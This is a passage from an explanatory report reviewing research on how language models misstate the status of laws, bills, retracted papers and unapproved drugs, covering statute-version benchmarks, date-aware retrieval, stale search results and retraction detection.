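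Two experts coded the texts, and a third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, checked 100 of them and largely agreed. At least one broad conclusion appeared in 54% of the original abstracts. Across all models, the odds that a summary contained one were about twice as high.

The newer models, which the researchers tested in March 2025, differed widely. The next table shows how often a summary of a medical abstract contained a broad conclusion that was not in the abstract.

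| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |

Across the models, an instruction to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The instruction in the later study by Belem and colleagues did some good, perhaps because it named the specific thing to preserve. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and measured different changes.

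The findings on randomness also conflict. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the least random setting cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, and they recommend it for important work. In the experiments on certainty, a similar setting produced worse results. There is no good reason to expect either effect when summarizing bills.

The researchers could compare the models with people on the 100 full articles, because *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors, had already summarized them. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. But the *Journal Watch* writers were medical experts writing for other experts, and the models might have compared much better with a university press office.

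### What this means for "the bill would ban"

None of these experiments used summaries of bills or draft standards, and Belem and colleagues list law among the fields that future work should cover. These rates do not apply directly to such summaries, because losing a hedge about evidence is different from misstating a procedural stage. In "the drug may reduce pain", "may" indicates how strong the evidence is, while in "the bill would ban disposable vapes", "would" indicates that the ban depends on the bill becoming law. A reporter who has read the bill and is completely sure of what is in it would still write "would".

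A rewrite can therefore change how certain a sentence is without changing the status it describes, or the reverse. Suppose the original sentence is "The bill would probably ban most disposable vapes", where "probably" reflects some doubt about how the bill defines a vape.

| Rewrite | Certainty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The bill would ban most disposable vapes. | Raised | Correct |
| The bill might ban most disposable vapes. | Lowered | Correct |
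| The law probably bans most disposable vapes. | Unchanged | False enactment |
| The law bans most disposable vapes. | Raised | False enactment |

A judge that compared only certainty would object to the two harmless rewrites and approve one of the false enactments.

The other study has a similar gap. Peters and Chin-Yee counted changes from the past tense to the present, so their figures don't show how often models change "would ban" to "bans". That looks like the same kind of error, since both changes turn a limited statement into a general one.

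Dropping "would" is also not always an error. Journalists often write "the bill bans disposable vapes" when describing a proposal, and readers can still tell from the word "bill" that it may not be law. A news article usually contains several such signals, including "proposed", "lawmakers will vote" and "if the governor signs it". A summary falsely presents a proposal as enacted only when it loses all of these signals or contradicts them, for instance by calling the bill a law. This error should therefore be rarer than the distortion rates above suggest.

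The protection is weakest in very short summaries, which may have room for only one signal, and in text that several systems have rewritten in turn. A company might use one tool to summarize a bill, another to condense the summary into a newsletter, and a chatbot to answer questions from the newsletter. If signals of status behave like the hedges in the X-ray reports, each step would remove a few more. News style is also likely to cause trouble, because it favors short, definite statements.

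### Checklists for summaries

A more direct method is to ask a judge about proposals. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a model write 30 questions for checking a summary against its source. Several concern lost uncertainty, and one of these asks whether the summary presents a hypothesis or preliminary finding as an established fact. Another question, very close to a test for false enactment, asks whether the summary describes something as having happened when the source presents it as "planned, proposed, or speculative".

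A judge model scores the summary from 1 to 10 on each question, and the system averages the scores within five groups of six questions. A small neural network, trained on human-labeled English examples, then uses the averages to decide whether the summary is faithful. Sheth and colleagues tested this on summaries of BBC news articles in eight other languages. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives faithful and unfaithful summaries equal weight as groups, so guessing scores 50%. With the large Qwen3 model as judge, the checklist averaged 74.9%, against 70.1% when the same model judged without it. Results ranged from 64.7% in Amharic to 85.5% in Spanish.

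These figures are for the verdict on the whole summary. The researchers did not report how often the question about proposals found an error, or how often the judge answered it correctly. Averaging also makes the question less useful for finding false enactments, because a summary can fail it badly and still do well on the other five questions in its group. Anyone checking summaries of bills would need to look at that answer separately. They would probably also need to reword the question, because it asks about things described as having happened in the past, and most false enactments would probably be in the present tense.

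## Do models know which laws are in force, and does search help?

A model that isn't given the text of a law has to answer questions about it from memory or by searching. In 2026, several research groups tested how well models do this with Chinese, German, French and Thai law. Most of their questions depend on which version of a law applied on a given date, so the results cover stale status and the reverse mistake, applying a newer version to a time before it took effect. They don't cover false enactment, because all the questions concern enacted laws rather than failed bills.

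### Chinese statutes and their dates

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LexKairos*, gave eight models nine tasks about time in Chinese law. Three of the tasks concern the history of statutes, as in these sample questions about China's Arbitration Law:

| Task | Questions | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the effective date | 485 | When did the 2009 amendment take effect? | August 27, 2009 |
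| Name the version in force | 452 | Which version was in force on March 2, 1998? | The original |
| Say whether a version was in force | 480 | Was the original in force on July 25, 1995? | No |

China's legislature adopted the Arbitration Law in August 1994, but the law didn't take effect until September 1995. The yes-or-no example therefore depends on the difference between an enacted law and a law in force.

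To make the questions, the researchers collected public records of each version's adoption date, effective date and later revisions. A program used fixed rules to turn these records into questions and answers. For example, if the original took effect in 1995 and the next version in 2009, those dates are enough to determine that the original was in force in 1998. The researchers then checked the results by hand and removed duplicates and poor questions.

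The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with extended reasoning. The models had no search tool.

| Model | Effective date | Name of version | In force or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6 → 80.6 | 60.0 → 58.6 | 66.9 → 90.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 → 85.8 | 59.5 → 60.6 | 64.2 → 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.5 → 85.4 | 45.6 → 57.7 | 60.8 → 90.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 45.0 → 59.0 | 40.0 → 37.4 | 49.2 → 78.9 |
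| LegalOne 8B | 43.7 → 74.2 | 24.6 → 47.1 | 54.8 → 86.9 |

The yes-or-no scores are inflated because random guessing would get about 50% of the answers right. A model that always answered yes would score the share of the 480 questions whose correct answer is yes, which the LexKairos paper does not state. The weakest models scored between 45% and 55%, which is consistent with random guessing. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, got only 6.6% of the effective dates right but 53.5% of the yes-or-no questions.

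If chance is 50%, GPT-5.4 was only a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score without reasoning, and about four fifths of the way with it. The scores don't show whether its mistakes came from treating old versions as current or from rejecting versions that were in force.

Reasoning made little difference to how accurately GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave effective dates, but it raised their scores on yes-or-no questions by 24 and 29 percentage points. These models probably already had the dates in memory and needed the intermediate steps to compare them. With reasoning, LegalOne, a small model trained on legal text, also became much better at giving the dates.

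Even with reasoning, models still named the wrong version of a law. On average, 85% of the wrong answers gave the right law with the wrong version label. GPT-5.4 without reasoning usually left the label off, which the test counts as naming the original version. Some of these mistakes may come from the strict answer format, since people often use a law's plain name for its current text. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 left the label off less often but more often added one where none belonged.

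### German questions with a date in the facts

A lawyer is much more likely to describe what happened and ask a chatbot who is in the right than to ask for a version label. The model then has to infer that the date matters. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested this with German law. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 questions from old and new versions of six statutes, and two law students and a lawyer accepted 312 of them. They rejected, among others, questions that had the same answer under both versions.

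There are three categories:

- **Changes after the training cutoff (115 questions).** A tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid, because since January 1, 2025 the law has no longer required a signed letter.
- **Older law, one provision (113 questions).** A police officer orders a blood test for a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful, because the rule that now allows it took effect that August.
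- **Older law, several provisions (84 questions).** An auditor's carelessness in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The company can recover only €1 million, which was the limit at the time, although the current limit of €1.5 million would cover the whole loss.

The researchers tested each model from memory, with web search, and with two retrieval systems built on a store of dated statutes. Both systems take the date from the question and discard every version that was not in force on that date. One retrieves provisions whose wording resembles the question, and the other has the model choose provisions from the statute's table of contents.

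Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers. On a sample of 192, its scores agreed well with a legal expert's. The table shows the percentage of answers that received full marks for applying the right version.

| Questions | Model | Memory | Web search | Dated store, by similarity | Dated store, by contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After cutoff | ChatGPT-5.1 | 14 | 17 | 75 | 73 |
| After cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 5 | 56 | 70 | 71 |
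| Older law, one provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 35 | 45 | 56 | 48 |
| Older law, one provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 73 | 68 |
| Older law, one provision | DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | 15 | 48 | 47 |
| Older law, several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 18 | 31 | 40 | 50 |
| Older law, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 58 | 52 | 67 |
| Older law, several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 32 |

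Answering from memory, ChatGPT-5.1 did not get the version of the law right in 86% of the questions about recent changes. It applied a superseded rule in at most that share, because some of those answers cited the wrong provision. It never declined to answer, and Prior and colleagues report that the models mostly applied the old rules with confidence. Similarly, ChatGPT-5.2 wrongly preferred newer law in at most 65% of the questions on a single older provision.

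The upper limits for the Claude models are less informative. The prompt told every model to rely only on the legal texts provided and to decline if they were insufficient, but the memory test provided no texts. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions on a single older provision, as the prompt arguably required.

Models reached correct conclusions much more often than they reasoned correctly. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the correct conclusion on 40% of the questions about recent changes but received full marks for its reasoning on none of them. Many of the questions have only two possible answers, such as lawful or unlawful, so a test of status that graded only the conclusion would give models credit for lucky guesses.

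Web search helped some models far more than others. It raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's score for using the right version from 5% to 56%, but ChatGPT-5.1's only from 14% to 17%. DeepSeek V3.2 had no search tool of its own, so the researchers' software ran the searches and gave it short extracts, which barely helped.

Search also worked better for recent events. Prior and colleagues split the older-law questions at October 2014. With web search, the average score for the correct conclusion was 0.20 to 0.24 higher for events after that date than for earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other settings, the difference was about 0.05 and could have been due to chance. The researchers suspect that search engines favor current text but call their evidence for a general bias toward newer law "mixed".

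### A default toward newer law

A much larger Chinese study, *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer bias. It collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in January 2021, but courts still generally apply the older law to events before that date. The courts applied an older statute in half of the judgments and the Civil Code in the other half.

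The models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to list the provisions that applied. The score is the number of provisions for which a model chose the same version as the court, divided by the number of provisions that the model or the court cited. The researchers drew 100 cases of each kind in each of four rounds, because running every case would have been expensive.

All nine models scored above 0.70 when the Civil Code applied and below 0.25 when older law did. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gap, scoring 0.82 and 0.01. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors came from applying the Civil Code where the court had applied older law. The opposite error never exceeded 14%.

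Ignorance of the law doesn't seem to be the main cause of the models' failures on older cases. When shown a provision and asked which of two statutes it came from, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on 16 questions about when the Civil Code applies to earlier events. General reasoning ability didn't explain the failures either, since scores on well-known reasoning tests hardly correlated with performance on these cases.

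A short reminder to consider when the events had happened and whether the law applied retroactively helped much more, even though it gave no rule for choosing. On the older cases, it raised GPT-5.4's score at low reasoning effort from 0.08 to 0.44, and DeepSeek V3.2's with reasoning from 0.09 to 0.39. Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort improved only from 0.01 to 0.11. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models usually have the knowledge they need but don't apply it unless prompted.

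That conclusion is plausible, but the researchers tried the reminder only on cases governed by older law. A reminder that simply pushed models toward older statutes would also have raised those scores, while making them worse on cases under the Civil Code. The results for newer models, which the researchers tested without a reminder, show that such a trade-off can happen:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Older law applies | Civil Code applies |
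|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | None | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Extra high | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Extra high | 0.27 | 0.70 |

In each pair, more reasoning improved the score on older cases and lowered it on newer ones. The gains were larger than the losses, so the models became better overall at telling the cases apart. But more effort didn't always help, as GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on the older cases at maximum effort than at medium.

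The study also counts some errors that would make no difference to a client. The Civil Code kept much of the older statutes' content, so a model can cite the wrong version and still describe the parties' rights correctly.

### When the version matters

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) measured how much difference the version of the law makes, using 1,670 test cases built from Thai court decisions. In one case from 2014, a woman had died leaving no husband, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court rejected the claim because the law then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. A later version does, so a model that uses the current text will probably answer that the sister should be paid.

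The researchers gave 13 models the sections the court had relied on, once in the version in force at the time and once in the current version. Three other models graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the marking scheme of the Thai bar examination. With the current text, scores fell by an average of 0.25 points where the legislature had amended a section. They fell by 0.79 points where it had repealed one, because there was often no current text to supply.

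Amendments lowered scores only when they changed the rule at issue, and the drop was then 0.45 points. Amendments that changed only the wording did not lower scores, even when they rewrote much of it. One of these replaced "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in a rule on dividing property after divorce, which left the answer in that case unchanged. A test that penalizes every use of a wrong version equally will therefore overstate the practical harm.

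The losses are small on a ten-point scale because many of these models were bad at applying the law even with the right text. None averaged more than 5.8. The better models lost more with the wrong version, up to 1.35 points on repealed sections. The researchers did not repeat this comparison with the leading commercial models.

### Search that takes account of dates

The obvious remedy is to search only the law that was in force on the relevant date. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that many legal search systems can't do this, because they store only the current version of each law.

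Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, report the largest improvement. They asked 11 models 209 questions about rates, thresholds and other figures that applied in French tax law on past dates. An answer was correct only if it gave the right article number and the right figure. The models averaged 3.0% from memory and 2.7% when given the current text of the right article. With a system that searched old and new versions and supplied the ones in force on the date in question, they averaged 98.3%.

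The two low figures are weak evidence of how models do on ordinary questions, because the researchers dropped any question that one of the models they tried could answer from memory and kept almost none whose answer still appeared in the current text. The 98.3% is more informative, because the system had to find both the article and the version by itself. But 84% of the questions mentioned the article number, and the answer was a figure that the model could copy from the text.

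The German questions were harder because a model had to work out which provisions mattered and then apply them to a story. This probably explains why the dated stores did less well there. Filtering by date removes the wrong versions, but the system can still retrieve the wrong provision, and the model can still misapply the right one.

A search system also has to use the right date. Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Time Travel?* that search agents (models that plan and run their own searches) rarely put dates in their queries. They tried to train a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to include them. Its training questions often named a year and covered 13 sets of amendments to Chinese law. The agent could search the web, open pages and consult a store of 16 major statutes, with every article marked with the dates it was in force.

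The researchers rewarded the agent for correct final answers in the required format, not for mentioning dates, but it learned to include dates in its queries anyway. Over 112 training steps, the number of queries with a date rose from about 100 to more than 250. In the final tests, the trained agent produced 502 dated queries on one set of questions and 537 on another, while other agents built on the same model produced between 97 and 227.

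The agent then scored 96.7 out of 100 on reciting the text of an article as it stood in a given year, while the best model without a statute store scored 63.3. Most of that gain probably comes from having the text available to copy. On the other six legal tasks in the main test, the agent did better than DeepSeek V3.2 on two, worse on three and the same on one. Searching by date helps a model find the right text, but the researchers did not show that it makes the model better at law in general.

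The newest commercial models need less help. In November 2026, Akarajaradwong and colleagues ranked 33 models on 500 of their Thai cases. They gave each model a search tool that automatically returned only the law in force on the date of the decision.

| Model | From memory | With dated search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.19 | 7.55 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 |
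| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher from memory than any open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) did with search. Six small models did slightly worse with the search tool than without it, and five of them rarely or never used it. Because the software chose the versions, the ranking doesn't show whether a model would have checked the date on its own.

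A dated official record can also help a model that checks answers. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests this approach with a list of which documents have replaced which.

### Likely causes

Researchers have tested parts of the explanation for these errors, but nobody appears to have tested any of it on bills.

One likely cause is the training data. *TiMoE* (2025) notes that developers usually combine text from all periods without separating it by time. A model may then learn both "the corporate tax rate is 33⅓%" and "the corporate tax rate is 25%", with little to connect either to a year.

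Some direct evidence suggests that the mix of dates in training data matters. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used the verb tenses that two small models pair with different years to infer which year they treat as the present. It compared the result with how often each year appears with each tense in the training data, and concluded that the data influences which year the models treat as the present. Fan and colleagues found that models recited statutes best in their 2021 and 2022 versions, near the end of the models' training data, and did worse on older and newer versions. Neither result shows that mixed dates cause a model to describe a proposed law as enacted.

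Another possible cause is that much of the writing about a bill was produced while it was pending. Commentators and law firms had almost eight months to explain the provisions of SB 1047 before the veto, while an article about the veto had less reason to repeat them in detail. A model could therefore learn the provisions well without reliably learning the outcome. This is conjecture, because nobody appears to have counted how much text about failed bills mentions that they failed.

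Even if this is true, it explains stale status better than false enactment. A model that learned mainly from articles about a pending bill should describe the bill as pending. Two plausible but untested explanations for false enactment are that the model drops the "would" and "if signed" in those articles, much as models drop hedges when they rewrite scientific findings, and that it assumes anything with numbered sections and penalties is a law.

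Huang and colleagues' results suggest that models may also make mistakes because they fail to consider relevant dates that they know. If that holds for bills, a model that treats SB 1047 as law in a compliance memo might still answer correctly when asked directly whether the bill was vetoed, which would be easy to check.

Stronger evidence supports the role of old pages in search results. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed, 100 of them in law. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to federal agencies. The researchers found questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then gave it one outdated document and asked again.

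The outdated document made Llama change 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and Qwen 37%. With a prompt to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5, a more capable model, also abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Reliance on an outdated document might explain Copilot's outdated answer about Sweden and NATO.

In another experiment with 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document and changed only the date for which the model had to answer. The models mostly gave the same answer for both dates. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and the largest Llama model did so in at least 47. An article about a pending bill can't contain such a statement, because its author doesn't yet know what will happen. The model would have to find the outcome on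 another page.

These experiments supplied the outdated documents, so they don't show how often a real search returns one. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied searches more directly in *Retrieved but Not Read*, using facts that had changed after the models' training. Models often answered from the short extracts on the results page without opening the pages, and outdated answers were more common when they relied on the extracts. For a bill, the extract could easily be a sentence about what it would require, with the veto mentioned further down the page.

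Search can therefore make a model miss a recent change in the law if it returns an old page, or miss the law that applied in the past if it favors new pages. Telling a model to prefer the newest source would help with the first problem and worsen the second.

### Failed bills

Akarajaradwong and colleagues reviewed 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions and found that 44 include statutes in their reference answers, but only 9 fully record which version. Most legal benchmarks do not grade models on the version, but the review's conclusion that none does is too strong, because LexKairos explicitly requires the version and the German study scores it.

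Even the tests that consider versions of a law leave out failed bills, because they draw on collections of enacted law, which don't include bills like SB 1047. Every law named in the questions is real and was in force at some time, so assuming that any measure described in detail became law doesn't lower a model's score. A model that makes this assumption could answer every question in LexKairos correctly and still say that a vetoed bill was enacted.

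The French collection comes close because it contains versions of tax articles that the legislature has adopted but that aren't yet in effect, some until as late as 2031. Cymbler and colleagues call the mistake of treating such a version as current "future-law leakage", but leave testing it for later. It would be an error about whether a law is in force rather than whether it has been enacted.

The Thai study has limited but more direct evidence. It checked the sections that models cited from memory against a collection of Thai statutes and counted a citation as invented if the law was not there, so a failed bill cited as a separate act would usually have counted as invented. Claude Fable 5.1 had no invented citations among 6,157, and Claude Fable 5.2 had one among 4,940, while one small open-weight model invented 53%. The best models therefore almost never cited a failed bill as a new act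 in these answers. But the questions came from decided court cases, which gave the models little reason to mention a bill. The check would also miss a failed amendment to an existing law, because the cited law and section would be real.

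## What is known about withdrawn research, trial-stage drugs and announced products?

Tests of legal knowledge leave out failed bills, but researchers have tested models on retracted papers. A journal retracts a paper by withdrawing it after publication, for example because of fraud, plagiarism or serious mistakes. A retracted paper is therefore more like a repealed law than a vetoed bill, and a model that treats it as sound is giving a stale status, not making a false enactment. Drugs in trials and announced products are closer to bills, but there is much less evidence about how models describe them.

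### Retracted papers

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models about 161 retracted articles that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs, so the models had a good chance to learn of the retractions. Each model saw an article's title and abstract and had to say, without searching the web, whether the article had been retracted.

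Thelwall also asked about 34,070 articles that journals had not retracted, once with the full text and once with only the title and abstract.

| Model | Retracted articles it recognized (of 161) | Retracted articles it missed | Valid articles it called retracted (full text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29 | 82% | 40 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 | 84% | 15 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 | 88% | 0 |

Among usable replies about articles that had not been retracted, 55 falsely claimed a retraction and 48,977 correctly said there was none, an error rate of 0.11%. This rate excludes nearly half of the replies, which gave no answer or ignored the required format. With only titles and abstracts, there were 28 false claims.

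The models clearly defaulted to "not retracted". A program that always gave this answer would have missed all 161 retracted articles but classified every other article correctly, for a combined score of more than 99%. The default doesn't seem to come from a general reluctance to criticize research. When Thelwall asked the same models whether the valid articles had clear errors in their methods, they answered yes for more than half of the articles in every journal, and Gemma 3 answered yes for almost all of them.

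The models' answers showed some knowledge of retractions. All three correctly identified the same 14 retracted articles. Independent guesses at the same rates would have produced less than one such match on average. But the retracted articles were famous and the valid ones mostly ordinary, so a model might have labelled an article as retracted because its claim was sensational. The models' explanations were often wrong. For example, Gemma 3 correctly stated that a journal had retracted a paper on superconductivity, but gave the reasons as fabricated data and poor reproducibility. The official notice cited the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

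The wording of the prompt may have led the test to underestimate the models' knowledge. They often explained a "no" by saying that the supplied text showed no sign of a retraction. Thelwall infers that they had only scanned the text, but his prompt told them to answer "from its title and abstract". Simply asking what they knew about the paper might have produced better results.

The models could usually recognize a retraction when the text stated it. Three articles in the larger set had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the models identified them as retracted in eight of nine attempts when given the full text. Older copies of these articles would lack the label, just as the final text of SB 1047 doesn't mention the veto.

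Most published papers are never retracted, so assuming that a paper still stands is usually correct. A model that assumed the same about bills would describe a failed bill as pending, so Thelwall's results are evidence about whether models report an outdated status, not whether they describe unenacted bills as law.

### Other questions about retractions

Models may also leave out a retraction when nobody asks about it. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to judge the quality of 217 articles, most of them retracted and the rest corrected or under suspicion. It judged each article 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Similarly, a user who requests a memo on SB 1047 needs to know about the veto, even if they don't ask about it.

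The same researchers took 61 claims from retracted articles and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. Its answers were yes or leaned towards yes about two thirds of the time. That isn't an error rate, because a claim in a retracted paper can still be true and other papers may support it.

Asking a different question can weaken the default. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes an experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers and asked which had been retracted. The list contained 50 retracted and 50 valid papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt, and 32 papers by other people named J. Boldt.

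On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's valid papers and about 4.5% of the other authors' papers, far more than the 0.11% in Thelwall's test. Asking models to pick retracted papers from a list probably makes them more likely to flag some. The higher rate for Boldt's papers suggests that the chatbots were partly guessing from Boldt's reputation. A model could similarly guess that a controversial bill had failed.

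Offline models can't look up a retraction notice. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free online tools on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. Ten of the articles were among the most cited, and five had been recently retracted. For each article, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why.

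| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct (of 15) | Articles included in overviews or lists without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools at the bottom are made for researchers. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of these tools depend on databases that their makers don't update often enough. One bad answer out of five was enough to fail an article, and "heavily criticized" didn't count as "retracted", so the first column may understate how often a tool could correctly report an article's status when asked directly. The second column can make a tool look better than it is, because a tool that never found an article couldn't include it without a warning.

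The researchers didn't ask about the retraction status of any valid articles, so a tool that called every paper retracted would have done well on the fourth question. The fifth question also revealed the answer to the fourth.

Tools can also avoid retracted papers without telling the user. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay suspects that some academic search tools rank retracted papers so low that they rarely appear, and notes that others exclude them. Neither method helps when a user uploads an old copy of a paper. If the file has no watermark or heading that mentions the retraction, the tool may have no more information about it than an offline model would.

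Low counts of retracted sources should be interpreted carefully for the same reason. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested chatbots on 93 questions drawn from retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT relied on retracted work in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT was also the best at finding the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek may have avoided the retracted papers mainly by failing to find them.

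### Proposals that have already failed

A model can also be shown a rejection and fail to act on it. Chen, Chen and Vong (2026), in *Visible but Not Avoided*, studied this with three open-weight models that were trying to improve a program for operating phone apps. In each round, a model chose one change from a catalog of 40. The software tested the change and kept it only if the program's accuracy rose by more than two percentage points. The model then saw a history of either recent attempts or all attempts, each marked as kept or not kept, and chose again.

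Choosing a rejected change again wasted a round, because the result was already known. In a simple test with a prepared list of rejected changes, the models chose one in only 5 of 180 cases. In runs of many rounds, they returned to a rejected change in 329 of 924 cases. The prepared lists consisted mostly of changes the models were unlikely to choose anyway. In the longer runs, the rejected changes were the models' own earlier choices, and the models still tended to choose them when the researchers removed the history.

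The researchers then took 120 situations from these runs and added a sentence just before the question.

| Added sentence | Choices that repeated a rejected change |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| A neutral list of the changes' codes | about 25% |
| The same list, described as changes already in use or already tried and rejected | 9% |
| The same description, plus "Do not propose any of them" | 3% |

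The description helped all three models. The further drop from 9% to 3% came almost entirely from one model and narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

The history already showed which changes the software had not kept, so the sentence mostly repeated this in plain words near the question. Similarly, Ahmed and colleagues found that models did much better with old medical and legal guidance once the prompt stated when it had stopped applying. A search tool might therefore make models less likely to treat SB 1047 as law by placing "vetoed on September 29, 2024" directly above the bill's text.

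That idea needs its own test, because suggesting a rejected change again, though a poor choice, is different from claiming that someone accepted it. The experiment also covered only one task and three fairly small models.

### How a drug gets approved or refused

A drug in trials resembles a pending bill. A company usually begins with small Phase 1 trials to check safety, then runs Phase 2 trials to look for benefits and find a suitable dose. Phase 3 trials test the drug in larger groups. If the results are good enough, the company applies for approval to a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA either approves the drug or sends a complete response letter, which explains why it can't approve the application in its current form.

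An FDA letter refusing to approve a drug is less final than a veto, because the company can fix the problems and apply again. The statement "The FDA refused to approve it" may therefore be correct one year and out of date the next.

Different public records cover drug trials and approvals. Registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov list trials and whether they are recruiting, complete or stopped, but not whether the drug later won approval. On ClinicalTrials.gov, "withdrawn" means that a trial stopped before enrolling anyone, not that the company has dropped the drug. The FDA's Drugs@FDA database covers approved drugs, so it is not a good source for refusals.

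Refusals are much harder to document. On July 10, 2025, the FDA published more than 200 of its refusals, called complete response letters, for applications from 2020 to 2024. *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that all the letters concerned products the agency later approved, and that most were already public but harder to find. A test question can therefore use "refused" as the correct answer for a date between a product's letter and its approval, but not for today.

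On September 4, 2025, the FDA released another 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn, and it promised to publish future letters promptly. According to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025), this was the first time the public could read letters for drugs that the FDA had not later approved. The FDA may since have approved some of the pending drugs, so a researcher would have to check the current status of each one.

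The FDA did not keep its promise to publish complete response letters promptly. *An Incomplete Response*, an October 2026 guest column in Life Science Leader, dates a pause to April of that year. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026), published on November 12, also reports an apparent pause.

The FDA has continued to refuse drugs. Hobbs reported in *Watchdog Wednesday* (2026) that Summit Therapeutics received a refusal letter for its lung cancer drug ivonescimab on November 13, and that Capricor Therapeutics received one a week later. If the agency isn't publishing its letters, anyone recording refusals has to rely largely on the companies' accounts.

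Europe publishes drug refusals more consistently than the United States. According to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, the European regulator publishes a short document about each refusal on the Friday after the meeting where it makes its recommendation. Full documentation follows two weeks after the European Commission's final decision. European and American decisions can differ, so a question about a drug needs to name the regulator as well as the date.

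### An unapproved drug that people already use

Retatrutide, a weekly injection that Eli Lilly is developing for obesity and other conditions, is an example of a drug whose status a model might get wrong. It was in Phase 3 trials on July 1, 2026, according to *A patient got the weight loss medication retatrutide before FDA approval* (Czopek, 2026). Later that month, Lilly still intended to apply for approval, according to *Lilly, with new data, to seek FDA approval of obesity drug retatrutide* (Jensen, 2026). The FDA had not approved the drug as of December 5, 2026.

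Retatrutide's published results resemble those of a finished product. *Retatrutide as a Unimolecular GIP/GLP-1/Glucagon Receptor Tri-Agonist*, a review of evidence up to September 11, counts five Phase 3 trials with positive main results, although only one had a full peer-reviewed report. In one of the other four, Lilly reported an average weight loss of 28.3% after 80 weeks.

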